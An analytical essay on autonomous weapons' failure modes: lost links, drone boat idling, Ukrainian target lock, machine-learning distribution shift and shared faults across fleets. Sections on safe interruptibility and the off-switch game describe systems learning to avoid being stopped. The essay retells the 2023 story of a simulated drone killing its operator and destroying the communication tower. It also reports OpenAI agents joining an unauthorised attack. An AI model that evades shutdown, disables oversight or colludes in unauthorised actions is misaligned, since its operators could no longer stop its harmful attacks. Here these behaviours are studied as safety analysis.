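The three rules change how often the drone can attack while it is out of contact, but they don't change the correction time, because none of them restores contact sooner. Over a long enough flight, the fail-dangerous drone does as much damage as the fail-deadly one, though it fires its last missile after four hours and 40 minutes instead of 70 minutes. A designer could prevent this by letting the drone use only two of its eight missiles for self-defence, which would limit the wrong attacks to two.

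The figures for the fail-safe drone are zero only if it has no approved targets left. If the operator had approved two targets before contact broke, the drone could make two wrong attacks, because the approvals were mistaken or because the situation had changed. A lorry that was carrying ammunition an hour ago may now be parked beside a school. In Kosovo, a fail-safe weapon with the F-15E crew's coordinates and no link would have continued to the church. The rule therefore works best if approvals expire quickly or apply only to targets that cannot move.

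Even self-defence can go wrong, as it did when the American F-16 pilot destroyed a friendly Patriot radar in 2003. A fail-dangerous drone could make the same mistake. On a tense border, it might respond to a warning shot by firing a missile and start the fighting its owners wanted to avoid. Scharre nevertheless thinks limited self-defence might be justified, though he acknowledges that such attacks would technically be fully autonomous.

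He also accepts that a fail-deadly weapon could sometimes pose less risk to friendly forces overall. This might be true of a ship's defences that lost contact with a remote operator during a missile attack.

The choice of rule also affects what an enemy gains by jamming. Jamming stops a fail-safe drone from attacking anything new, which gives the enemy a reason to do it. A fail-deadly drone keeps its weapons active after jamming cuts off its supervisor, so the enemy can choose when the drone operates without human control, though this usually puts the enemy in some danger. A military that relies on supervisors to prevent mistakes should therefore consider how easily someone else could cut them off from the drone.

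### Drone boats that stopped in the water

A machine can also respond to a failure by stopping. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in a May 2025 exercise when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels, and personnel worked through the night to tow them to shore, finishing at 9 a.m.

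It is not entirely clear how many boats failed. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same newspaper report, puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. The boats relied on Lattice, a program made by the American company Anduril. According to Martin Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company told the press that several uncrewed vessels had to be towed because of a software fault, which it said was fixed before testing resumed. These accounts are compatible if only some of the 30 boats idled.

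People disagreed more sharply about the danger. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected and checked the software configuration at once. Anduril said the failures reported in the press were a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests.

Idling is a very good response to lost control because it needs no outside command, and an armed boat that idled and held its fire would make no wrong attacks while it waited to be towed in. The correction time would be very long, from the launch until the next morning, but the damage potential from attacks would be zero.

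A stationary boat can still endanger others, and another test off California two months later was a more violent example. In a video obtained by Reuters, one drone boat has stalled and a second runs into its side, vaults over the deck and lands back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat hit a wave just before the collision and appeared to continue on its course afterwards. Reuters reports that the first boat stalled unexpectedly and that officials were trying to fix a software glitch, but does not report that the boat had refused commands. The stall would have been safe if the second boat had avoided the first.

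An idle machine may also start again. Some weeks before the collision, another autonomous vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Towing gave people physical access to the vessel, but it put the captain in danger because nobody had reliably cut the vessel's power.

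Many weapons cannot reach a safe state by standing still. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying until it lands or crashes, although it can stop attacking at once. A boat can drift until it is towed, but in wartime the enemy might reach it before the tow does.

### Jamming and target tracking in Ukraine

In Ukraine, operators often lose contact with their drones in the last part of an attack. Chomsky reports that Anduril, which has sent drones there since 2022, said jamming early in the war left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15%. The company gave this figure while explaining why two of its own drones had struggled, so it is a rough indication at best. It also does not measure how much onboard guidance has since improved hit rates.

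Ukrainian developers have responded with target lock, a last-mile autonomy function that lets a drone finish an attack on a marked target. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells it as a module, TFL-1, that fits several drone models. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, calls the function very useful because operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a Norwegian trade-press article, that people still fly the drones by hand until the last stretch.

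Some drones also find their way without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored maps. This helps a drone reach a place but does not select a target there.

Target lock removes the operator's last chance to call off an attack, but the drone still follows a target that a person has seen and chosen. A single-use drone of this kind can make only one wrong attack. The most likely errors are that the person misidentified the target or that civilians came close to it after the link failed. The tracking software can also cause an error if smoke or a building briefly hides a marked vehicle, because it has to find the vehicle again and could select a similar one nearby. It would then be following a vehicle that no person had chosen, although the drone's makers might still call the drone a semi-autonomous weapon.

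A further step is for the drone to choose a new target itself. An expert interviewed by UNN describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself if contact is lost. He warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. As with the Harpy, the operator has approved an area, and the potential damage depends on everything there that resembles a target.

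Ukraine's account of Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 is harder to classify. Trucks secretly carried drones close to Russian air bases, and Ukraine says the drones hit 41 aircraft. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports in *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль* (2026) that, according to Ukraine, drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. People had planned the routes to particular air bases full of military aircraft, but they may not have chosen the individual aircraft that each of those drones struck. Such a mission still has a much lower inherent hazard than a search over a town, because few civilian objects on the tarmac of a bomber base could be mistaken for a bomber.

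Experts disagree about how common the second kind of autonomy has become. Zhluktenko says that every system now on the battlefield keeps people involved to a significant degree, particularly in choosing targets. Another expert quoted by UNN reports seeing AI used to select and recognise targets in practically all the footage that Ukrainian units publish of long-range strikes on Russian supply lines. The two statements may partly describe the same drones, since "selecting" could mean picking out a truck that the operator has already marked. But practice in Zhluktenko's regiment may differ from that in other units, and footage of a strike does not show whether a person or AI chose the target.

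Russian V2U drones found without any equipment for contacting an operator are stronger evidence of a move beyond target lock. Such a drone has no link that could be jammed or used to stop it. A drone launched in this condition killed the three people in Zaporizhzhia. Jamming seems to have pushed both armies towards onboard guidance, but the evidence that it has pushed them to let software choose targets is stronger for Russia than for Ukraine.

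### How much autonomy a broken link requires

The military argument for full autonomy is that a force that depends on radio links will lose the use of its drones wherever an enemy can break those links. Drones that can choose their own targets can keep fighting without those links, attack a missile launcher that appears unexpectedly and defend themselves. They can also go where no commander would send a crew. Reuters reports that American military leaders want swarms of drones in the air and at sea to hinder a possible Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait, and that the United States is trying to build a naval fleet that can move without human command.

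The argument applies mainly to targets that nobody has found before the link fails. A person can approve a strike on a fixed target, such as a bridge or an air base, before launch, and the weapon can then fly there alone. Target lock can handle many moving targets if the operator loses contact only at the end. Scharre calls the value of fully autonomous weapons "less clear" than that of supervised defences, and doubts that offensive ones would be necessary even in contested areas.

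He points out that jamming rarely removes all communication. Capable militaries can use links that resist it, though these have a short range and carry little data. He proposes keeping people close enough to use these links. Uncrewed vehicles would go first, and crews in vehicles further back would approve their targets. Homing missiles already steer themselves to a chosen target, so the link would only need to carry a picture to the crew and their answer back.

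This would keep the correction time short for the eight-missile drone, but the crews would be closer to the enemy than operators in a distant base, and their transmissions might reveal where they are. That gives up some of the safety that uncrewed vehicles are meant to provide. The proposal is also less convincing underwater, where even short links are difficult. And since a short-range link can fail too, the drone would still need one of the three rules for losing contact. Ukraine's use of sea drones in the Black Sea gives the proposal some support. Reuters reports that these drones, which are mainly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each, have effectively neutralised Russia's fleet there. But distances in the western Pacific are greater, and a Chinese force might jam more effectively, so success in the Black Sea doesn't show that the proposal would work off Taiwan.

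Scharre was especially doubtful about autonomous weapons that target people, because soldiers on foot move slowly enough for a person to approve each attack, and because he expected communications to fail mainly in places where the useful targets would be radars, missile launchers and airfields. The war in Ukraine has weakened the second argument. Jamming there affects small drones used to hunt individual soldiers and vehicles near the front, so the pressure to automate extends to the attacks most dangerous for civilians.

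In *Navigating the Minefield*, US Army colonel Bell (2025) accepts that autonomy is most appealing where communication fails. He would allow only limited autonomous responses there, under strict conditions programmed in advance, and argues that fears of falling behind do not outweigh the need for such controls. His position would permit a fail-safe weapon and perhaps a narrowly restricted fail-dangerous one.

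The history Bell describes suggests this would be hard to maintain. Before the First World War, naval rules required warships to stop and search merchant ships and ensure the crew's safety before sinking them. Germany abandoned the rules for its submarines in 1915, under pressure from the British blockade. The United States supported them between the wars, then waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Changing a drone from fail-safe to fail-deadly might take only a new software setting. A military's assurance that its drones are fail-safe in peacetime is therefore a weaker safeguard than using drones that cannot search for targets at all.

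Another argument for doing without contact is that it leaves no link for an enemy to take over. Scharre answers that malicious software could still reach a weapon by other routes, such as during maintenance, and that without a link operators could not recall the weapon or give it a new task if it went wrong for any reason. He expects keeping the link to be less risky, with good computer security and a way of checking that commands are genuine.

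The eight-missile drone makes his reasoning easier to follow. Assume that an operator with a working link stops an ordinary malfunction after one wrong attack, and that a drone without a link makes all eight. Assume also that an intruder who takes over the link fires all eight missiles, and that cutting the link prevents every such takeover. In a period with f ordinary malfunctions and h takeovers, the totals are:

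With the link: f + 8h

Without the link: 8f

Cutting the link reduces wrong attacks only if h is greater than 7f/8, meaning more than seven takeovers for every eight ordinary malfunctions. With nine malfunctions and one takeover, keeping the link leads to 17 wrong attacks and cutting it leads to 72. The count treats all wrong attacks as equally harmful, which favours the link, because an intruder would choose the most harmful targets. It also assumes that the operator can use the link when it is needed. If jamming blocks it for most of the flight, an intruder could still take over the drone but the operator could seldom stop a malfunction, so the case for cutting the link becomes stronger.

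## How machine learning changes the risk

A working radio link lets somebody stop a drone after it attacks the wrong target, but how often it does so depends largely on its targeting software. Programmers can write the rules for recognising a target by hand, for instance by listing the frequencies of an enemy radar. With machine learning, they instead give a program many labelled examples, such as pictures of tanks and other vehicles, and the program adjusts a large set of numbers until its answers match the labels. Engineers call the result a model. This saves programmers from having to work out what distinguishes a tank from a truck, but often nobody can tell which features the model relies on.

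### Three ways a weapon can learn

Developers can train a model, test it and then leave it unchanged. They can also retrain it on data from the weapon's missions and install the new version before the next mission. In theory, the model could keep changing while the weapon is in the air.

The evidence is best for models trained before use. According to Ukrainian investigators, the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried software trained to recognise propane tanks. A drone that destroys itself on impact cannot bring back anything it learned. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes other weapons that reportedly use machine learning, such as the Turkish Kargu drone, but much of this rests on the makers' own descriptions. Hardware is also weak evidence. A Russian Lancet drone that Ukrainian forces captured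 in early 2023 contained an Nvidia processor well suited to recognising images, but the chip could have been for navigation.

Updates between missions are likely, though less well documented. Companies have offered Ukraine free products in exchange for live combat data, which is mainly used to train later versions. This shows that the companies intend to update their models, but not how often any particular weapon receives a new one or what tests the new version has to pass first.

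Learning during a mission is still a proposal or a sales claim. The Turkish company STM says its swarm software, BUMIN, can "learn, decide, and fulfil the mission", but this may mean only that the software contains a model trained beforehand.

### Effects on damage potential

The main safety argument for machine learning is that it could make failures rarer. Scharre calls automated systems brittle because they follow their instructions even when the situation no longer suits them. More sophisticated software can handle more situations by taking more variables into account. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) imagines a weapon that breaks off its attack when a child walks into the targeted building. A weapon that could do this reliably would fail less often. It would also have a lower K, the number of wrong targets within reach, because fewer objects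 would set it off by mistake.

But K can also rise. Older air-defence systems recognised a single category of target, such as incoming projectiles, while newer weapons often recognise many, and each new category has its own lookalikes. A commander may also send a more capable weapon to places where nobody would have used a simpler one. For example, a weapon that can usually tell tanks from buses may be sent to search a town, where each mistake does more harm.

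Machine learning can also lengthen the correction time. A supervisor notices an error by comparing what the weapon is doing with what it should be doing. That is fairly easy if the weapon's rule is to attack anything that transmits on certain frequencies. If a drone with a trained model turns towards a clump of trees, the supervisor may not know whether it has found a camouflaged launcher or made a mistake. After an update, the drone may also behave differently from the version the supervisor trained with, so strange behaviour is no longer a clear sign of a fault.

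If the weapon learns during a mission, the rate of wrong attacks can change while the failure is under way. A weapon in the air rarely receives feedback on whether the truck it has just destroyed was military. If the software treats every attack as a confirmed example of a military target, one mistake makes the next more likely.

Suppose the hypothetical drone with eight missiles makes its second wrong attack 10 minutes after the first, and each later interval is half as long as the one before. It fires its last missile just under 20 minutes after the first, so a supervisor who needs 25 minutes to stop it prevents none of the attacks. If the drone had a fixed model and attacked every 10 minutes, the same supervisor would limit it to three wrong attacks. Halving is an extreme assumption, since the drone still has to fly from one target to the next. If each interval is only a fifth shorter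 than the last, the drone makes four wrong attacks in 25 minutes.

### When the battlefield differs from the training data

In machine learning, "distribution shift" means using a model in conditions unlike those in its training data. It is a particular problem in war. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whom Kayser and Pletsch quote, says the training data has to closely resemble operational conditions. But enemies hide and disguise their equipment, and data from one war may not suit the next.

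Suppose developers train the eight-missile drone's software to tell military trucks from civilian ones. In their pictures, most of the military trucks are on dirt tracks and most of the civilian trucks are on paved roads, so the model learns to rely partly on the road surface. The developers test it on pictures from the same collection that they held back from training, and it mistakes 1% of the civilian trucks for military ones. This test cannot reveal that the model relies on the road surface, because the held-back pictures contain the same pattern.

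Some months later the drone patrols a district where shelling has closed the main road, and civilian drivers are using the dirt tracks. The model now mistakes 30% of their trucks for military ones. Twenty civilian trucks and no military ones pass within the drone's view each hour. The table shows the number of wrong attacks, counted from the first mistake, if the drone has eight hours of flight left at that point and errors occur at regular intervals. It also includes a milder shift for comparison.

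| Civilian trucks mistaken for military | Time between wrong attacks | Wrong attacks if a supervisor needs 25 minutes | Wrong attacks if nobody can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in the test | 5 hours | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 30 minutes | 1 | 8 |
| 30% | 10 minutes | 3 | 8 |

The drone and its software are the same in every row. A supervisor fully offsets the milder shift but only partly offsets the larger one. The shift also raises the risk over a whole flight. If errors are independent, a drone that passes 40 civilian trucks in two hours has about a 33% chance of attacking at least one at the tested error rate, and is almost certain to do so at the 30% rate.

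Kayser and Pletsch give a civilian example of the same flaw. An algorithm meant to distinguish huskies from wolves had learned to treat snow as the sign of a wolf, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. Devitt discusses a condition for knowledge, proposed by the philosopher Robert Nozick, that would exclude such lucky successes. An observer knows that a person is a civilian only if the observer would not have believed it had the person been a combatant. The algorithm fails the equivalent test for wolves, since it could also label a husky in the snow a wolf, and testing it on ordinary wolf pictures would not reveal this flaw.

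Models can also fail when people behave in unfamiliar ways. In one test, a target-recognition system failed to detect marines who hid in boxes or did somersaults. If an attacking weapon failed to detect its target in this way, it would only miss an opportunity to strike. But if the weapon relied on the same system to hold fire when friendly soldiers or civilians were near the target, failing to detect them could cause an unintended engagement.

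A model can also become more dangerous without becoming less accurate. Suppose a drone's model recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for military ones. About 1% of the drone's attacks would be on civilian trucks if it encountered 50 of each kind, but about 17% would be if it encountered five military trucks and 95 civilian ones. A commander who moves the drone from the front to a supply road may see no change in its test scores, but a much larger share of its attacks will hit civilians.

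Enemies can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Kayser and Pletsch mention an algorithm that mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign, and a 3D-printed turtle that an algorithm identified as a gun because of the pattern on its shell. An army could use such tricks to hide a launcher or to lead a weapon to attack something civilian.

### Opacity and the limits of testing

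In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune gave an early demonstration of how strange a model's errors can be. Scharre recounts that they studied neural networks, which are models made of many connected layers of simple calculations. These networks generally identified objects as well as people do. But they also labelled some pictures as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, when people saw only static or wavy lines.

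Developers have changed image recognition a great deal since that finding, so the figure cannot be used to estimate the error rate of a weapon built today. It does help explain what a confidence score means. A typical classifier divides 100% among the categories it was trained on, so a meaningless picture can score highly because it fits one category better than the others. Allowing a drone to attack only above 99% confidence therefore does not limit its errors to 1%, especially in unfamiliar surroundings.

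Scharre is less worried by the number of errors than by how different they are from human errors. A planner can guess that a model might confuse a bus with a troop carrier and keep the weapon away from bus routes, but cannot plan for errors based on resemblances that people do not see.

Software with hand-written rules can also be too large to test completely. NASA removed every known error from about 500,000 lines of space shuttle code, but this took teams of engineers a great deal of work and depended on code that people could read. A machine learning model consists of numbers, so reviewers cannot look for a written rule such as "attack trucks on dirt tracks". Kayser and Pletsch cite work by Rudin and Radin arguing that a model does not always have to be opaque to be accurate. With a more readable model, testers might discover the reliance on dirt tracks before the drone flew.

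Testers who can't see inside a model have to rely on counting its mistakes. If it makes no mistakes in N independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/N. After 3,000 perfect trials with civilian trucks, the model could still mistake one truck in 1,000 for a target. For a drone that passes 20 trucks an hour, that would be one wrong attack every 50 hours of flight on average. Even this limit holds only if the trials resemble the conditions where the drone will be used.

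A model that works well on average can also work badly for a particular group. Gebru and Buolamwini found that some facial-recognition systems made errors on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of white men. A weapon that recognised faces would need separate tests for each group it might encounter.

Each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because they were run on a different model. Retraining on pictures of civilian trucks on dirt tracks could correct errors with those trucks but create new ones, perhaps with tractors. Developers can quickly test the new version on stored pictures, but flight trials take longer. One update may also reach every drone of the type. Knight Capital's trading loss also came partly from a software change that the firm had not retested.

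If a model changes during a mission, nobody can test the new version before it selects a target. Testers can examine only its learning procedure and any fixed limits on what it may change.

### How a system could learn to avoid interruption

The concern that a system might resist a stop command applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earned more. If people often interrupt an activity before the reward arrives, the system records a lower return for that activity and may turn to others, even without any fear of being switched off. A model that only labels pictures has no means of resisting a stop command.

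*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time spent going out, the outdoor job is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended.

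An armed drone could learn to prefer areas where its operator cannot stop it. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for each mission it completes within radio range and 0.9 for each mission beyond it. If the operator stops half of the missions within range, and stopped missions receive no reward, the average reward there falls to 0.5, so the drone learns to prefer missions out of range.

Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act as though it would never be interrupted again. Whether it does so depends on how it updates its estimates. They compare two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate the long-term value of an action a in a situation s by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of what follows:

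Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here r is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. When the operator forces the drone to stop, Sarsa includes the stop in its estimate, so the first area looks worse. Q-learning uses the best available action, whether or not the drone was allowed to take it, and still values the first area at 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, though a small change to Sarsa's update makes it safely interruptible too.

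Their proof assumes conditions that are easier to meet in a simulator than on a battlefield. The system must be able to get from any situation to any other and try every action an unlimited number of times, which is impossible for a drone that can be shot down. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so it provides little assurance about a weapon's first hundred missions.

Another condition of the proof, which lets the system ignore some interruptions while it learns, is a bigger problem for a weapon. Constant interruptions could keep the system from exploring enough, so the proof allows this as long as the ignored share shrinks towards zero. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, with its constant set to 1, the system would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, though a smaller constant would lower that figure. An ignored stop command harms nobody in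 a simulator, which is a good reason to finish this kind of training there.

The result also assumes that people have specified the right reward. A safely interruptible drone with a badly chosen reward could still attack the wrong trucks, but it would not have learned to evade the person trying to stop it, which would help keep the correction time short.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that can plan ahead would have a reason to leave its off switch working. A robot is considering an action but does not know how much good or harm the action would do to the human it serves. It can act at once and bypass the switch, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

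Suppose a drone estimates a 60% chance that an object is a missile launcher and a 40% chance that it is a civilian truck. Attacking a launcher is worth 10, and attacking a truck is worth −10.

Attack at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switch off: 0

Wait for a supervisor who is always right: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the supervisor prevents the harmful attack and allows the useful one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot does better by leaving its off switch enabled if the human always chooses correctly and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

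The result is less reassuring once the human makes mistakes. Let p be the drone's estimated probability that the object is a launcher, with p at least one half, and let e be the supervisor's error rate, the same for launchers and civilian trucks. Waiting is then worth 10(p − e), and attacking at once is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is better only if:

e < 1 − p

The drone therefore defers only to a supervisor whose expected error rate is lower than its own. At 60% confidence in its target, it defers to anyone who is wrong less than 40% of the time. At 99.6% confidence, the supervisor's error rate has to be below 0.4%. The West Point cadets misidentified 23% of aircraft in their practice rounds, so a drone that expected the same error rate from its supervisor would bypass the switch once its confidence exceeded 77%. A model that is confidently wrong thus selects the wrong target and also makes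 a planning system more likely to disregard the person who objects.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that designers cannot solve this by making a robot doubt everything, because it would then be of little use. They want its uncertainty to match the evidence. They also acknowledge that their game covers only a single decision, in which the human is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

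Later papers have relaxed some of the original model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original statistical assumptions as typically unrealistic and covers any pattern of robot uncertainty and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational.

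The change most relevant to weapons comes from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), in which the machine knows things that the human does not. The paper shows that even a machine assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids being switched off, because the human might make the wrong choice for lack of information. A drone with a good camera and a poor radio link would similarly know things that its operator does not. Sending the operator a little more information does not always help, since the paper also shows that limited communication can make the machine defer less.

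All of this is theory about systems that pursue a goal and can foresee the effect of a stop command. A drone can recognise propane tanks and fly into them without either ability. The theory becomes relevant if militaries use reinforcement learning or planning software to control whole missions, including how a weapon responds to its operator.

### The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator

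A well-known story of a weapon behaving as the theory predicts comes from a thought experiment, not a test. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI testing and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in May 2023. According to the society's original summary, he described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. In this account, the drone killed the operator for getting in the way. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

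On 2 June an Air Force spokesperson said the service had not run any such simulation, according to Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Hamilton said he had misspoken and that "we've never run that experiment," though he considered the outcome plausible. Kayser and Pletsch argued four months later that what matters is that it could have happened. That is a fair reason to study the problem, but an invented example is not evidence that it occurs.

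The story illustrates a design mistake, because the imaginary trainers punished one way of escaping control but left the reward for escaping in place, so the drone found another way. Orseau and Armstrong's approach would instead keep the operator's interruptions from lowering the value of obedient behaviour. Even in the story, the drone needed a simulator in which attacking the operator and the tower was possible and led to more points.

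### Learning after release or freezing the model

The case for letting a weapon learn after its release is that wars change faster than developers can anticipate. A frozen model that mistakes civilian trucks for military ones will keep doing so until someone replaces it. If this fault causes two mistaken attacks a day across an armed force, there will be six if developers install a hurried correction after three days, but 60 if they test the correction for 30 days while the weapons stay in use.

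However, the hurried correction may contain a new fault. If that fault would cause another 60 wrong attacks before anyone removed it, hurrying still causes less harm on average as long as the chance of such a fault is below 90%. If it would cause 600, the chance must be below 9%. Without the tests, developers have little basis for estimating either the chance of a new fault or the number of wrong attacks it would cause.

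The comparison also leaves out the safer option of not using the drones until the new version has passed its tests. This prevents the wrong attacks, but missions are lost. That loss is acceptable for drones that hunt trucks, but perhaps not for a ship's missile defences, which the crew cannot do without for a month. Quick updates are therefore easiest to justify for defensive systems, and few civilian objects tend to resemble the targets of those systems.

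Freezing the model during each mission gives up much less, because developers can still collect data, retrain the model at base and test the new version before it flies. Learning in flight would only add the ability to adapt during a mission, for example to a new kind of decoy that appears halfway through a long patrol. Kayser and Pletsch would rule out such learning for targeting. Some of it might be acceptable for other functions, such as adjusting the controls after wing damage, provided that it cannot change what the drone attacks or how far it may go.

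## What changes when many weapons are used at once

Developers usually install a new model in every drone of the same type, so a fault in one drone's software is probably in all of them. Scharre therefore asks militaries to also consider aggregate damage potential, the harm that all autonomous weapons of one type operating at the same time could do if they began to fail.

### Fifty drones with the same fault

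If N identical weapons fail in the same way, the formula for a single weapon needs only one more factor:

D (total) = N × h × n

As before, h is the harm done by each wrong attack, and n is the number of wrong attacks each weapon makes.

Suppose a military sends out 50 of the hypothetical eight-missile drones, the same software fault makes each one attack a wrong target every 10 minutes, and each attack kills two people. If every drone has an operator who approves one wrong attack and then halts the drone, there are up to 50 wrong attacks and 100 deaths. If the drones attack by themselves and supervisors stop them all after 25 minutes, there are 150 wrong attacks and 300 deaths. If nobody can stop them, there are 400 wrong attacks and 800 deaths.

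These totals assume that the drones do not run out of wrong targets. If all 50 patrol one district that contains only 90 civilian trucks, they can destroy at most 90, however many missiles they have left.

The totals also apply only if no supervisor warns the others. Suppose the drones reach their first wrong targets two minutes apart instead of all at once. If each supervisor stops only their own drone, 25 minutes after its first wrong attack, the drones still make 150 wrong attacks. If the first supervisor's warning stops all 50 drones 25 minutes after the first wrong attack by any of them, they make only 24, because 37 of the drones have not yet attacked anything.

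A shared fault is easier to deal with in one respect, since anyone who finds it in one drone has found it in all of them. This helps only if the failures are spread out over time and somebody knows which drones have the same software. A commander must also be willing to stop using the whole fleet because of one mistake, as American forces did in 2003 when they put their Patriot missile systems on standby.

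### What makes weapons fail together

A flaw shared by many weapons can have no effect for years. Whether it leads to a common-mode failure, in which they all fail at once, depends on what triggers it. The eight F-22s whose computers failed at the international date line had the same software and crossed the line together. Scharre, relying on a retired general's remarks on CNN, says the failure nearly led to the loss of the aircraft. If one F-22 had crossed an hour before the others, its pilot might have been able to warn them.

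For weapons, the trigger could be a date, a place, a new kind of decoy or the loss of a shared radio network. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a network failure at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, on 18 November 2021. It happened during the final trials of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop swarms of small drones and ground robots for use in cities. The robots carried no real weapons. A fault in the mobile network cut the commanders off from their vehicles, and the team restarted the network and the vehicles several times over the next half hour.

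Nobody was in danger from these robots, but a similar fault in an armed swarm would leave every drone unsupervised at once. If the drones were fail-deadly, all of them could keep choosing targets.

A software change can also reach a whole swarm quickly. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, from the arms company Northrop Grumman, which changed how drones with low batteries chose a landing place during work at Fort Campbell. The team wrote the change and tested it in simulation within two hours, then used it the same day on more than 70 aircraft. The paper reports no accident as a result. This speed helps when a team needs to correct a fault, but it is dangerous if the change introduces one, as when Knight Capital's attempted repair spread the problem to seven more servers.

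The same team brought 97 ground vehicles of one model. Errors in their sensors and position estimates kept them from moving precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team took part mainly in the first phase of the mission. More vehicles of the same model would not have solved this. Extra weapons, which militaries often treat as insurance against losses, can make up for those losses only if they do not fail for the same reason.

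Machines that exchange information can also pass on their errors. If one drone mistakes a civilian truck for a missile launcher and sends its position to the others, they may attack it even if their own cameras would have identified it correctly. Computer programs that were not weapons have already drawn one another into harmful behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* report that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one unauthorised attack.

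Scharre thinks people are less likely to fail together, because different people in the same situation often reach different conclusions. One person's mistake can cause many casualties, but he considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same mistake. Suppose the faulty software sends 50 operators a wrong target for approval, and each has a 10% chance of approving it. If they judge independently, five approve on average, and the chance that all 50 do is negligible.

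But their judgements may not be independent. If all 50 have been told that the enemy is moving missiles in white trucks, and each sees a white truck, most may approve. Automation bias also makes their judgements less independent. People therefore protect a fleet against common-mode failure only if they have some information that did not come from the software.

Using different software in different drones is another way to avoid identical mistakes. If half of the 50 drones have one program and half have another, a fault in one program can cause at most 200 wrong attacks instead of 400. But either program could be faulty, so if each is as likely to fail as the original, the chance of at least one failure almost doubles. The average harm stays the same, but 400 wrong attacks become much less likely, provided that the programs don't share the same faults. Two models trained on the same pictures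 may both have learned to associate military trucks with dirt tracks, and could then make the same mistakes.

### Why averages hide the difference

Shared faults can make a disaster far more likely without changing the average number of failures. Suppose a military sends out 1,000 weapons, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being faulty on that mission. On average one weapon is faulty, whether the faults are independent or shared.

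| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty weapons | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none is faulty | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more are faulty | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 are faulty | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

If each faulty weapon makes eight wrong attacks, the average is eight per mission in both columns. With independent faults, a military can plan for one or two faulty weapons and will almost never see ten. With a shared fault, most missions will have no faulty weapons, but one in 1,000 will have up to 8,000 wrong attacks at the same time.

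A shared fault can determine the worst case even if it accounts for little of the risk. Suppose a tenth of each weapon's chance of failure comes from a cause common to all of them, and the rest is independent. All 1,000 weapons then fail together once in 10,000 missions. That is nearly 1,000 times as likely as ten or more failures would be if all faults were independent.

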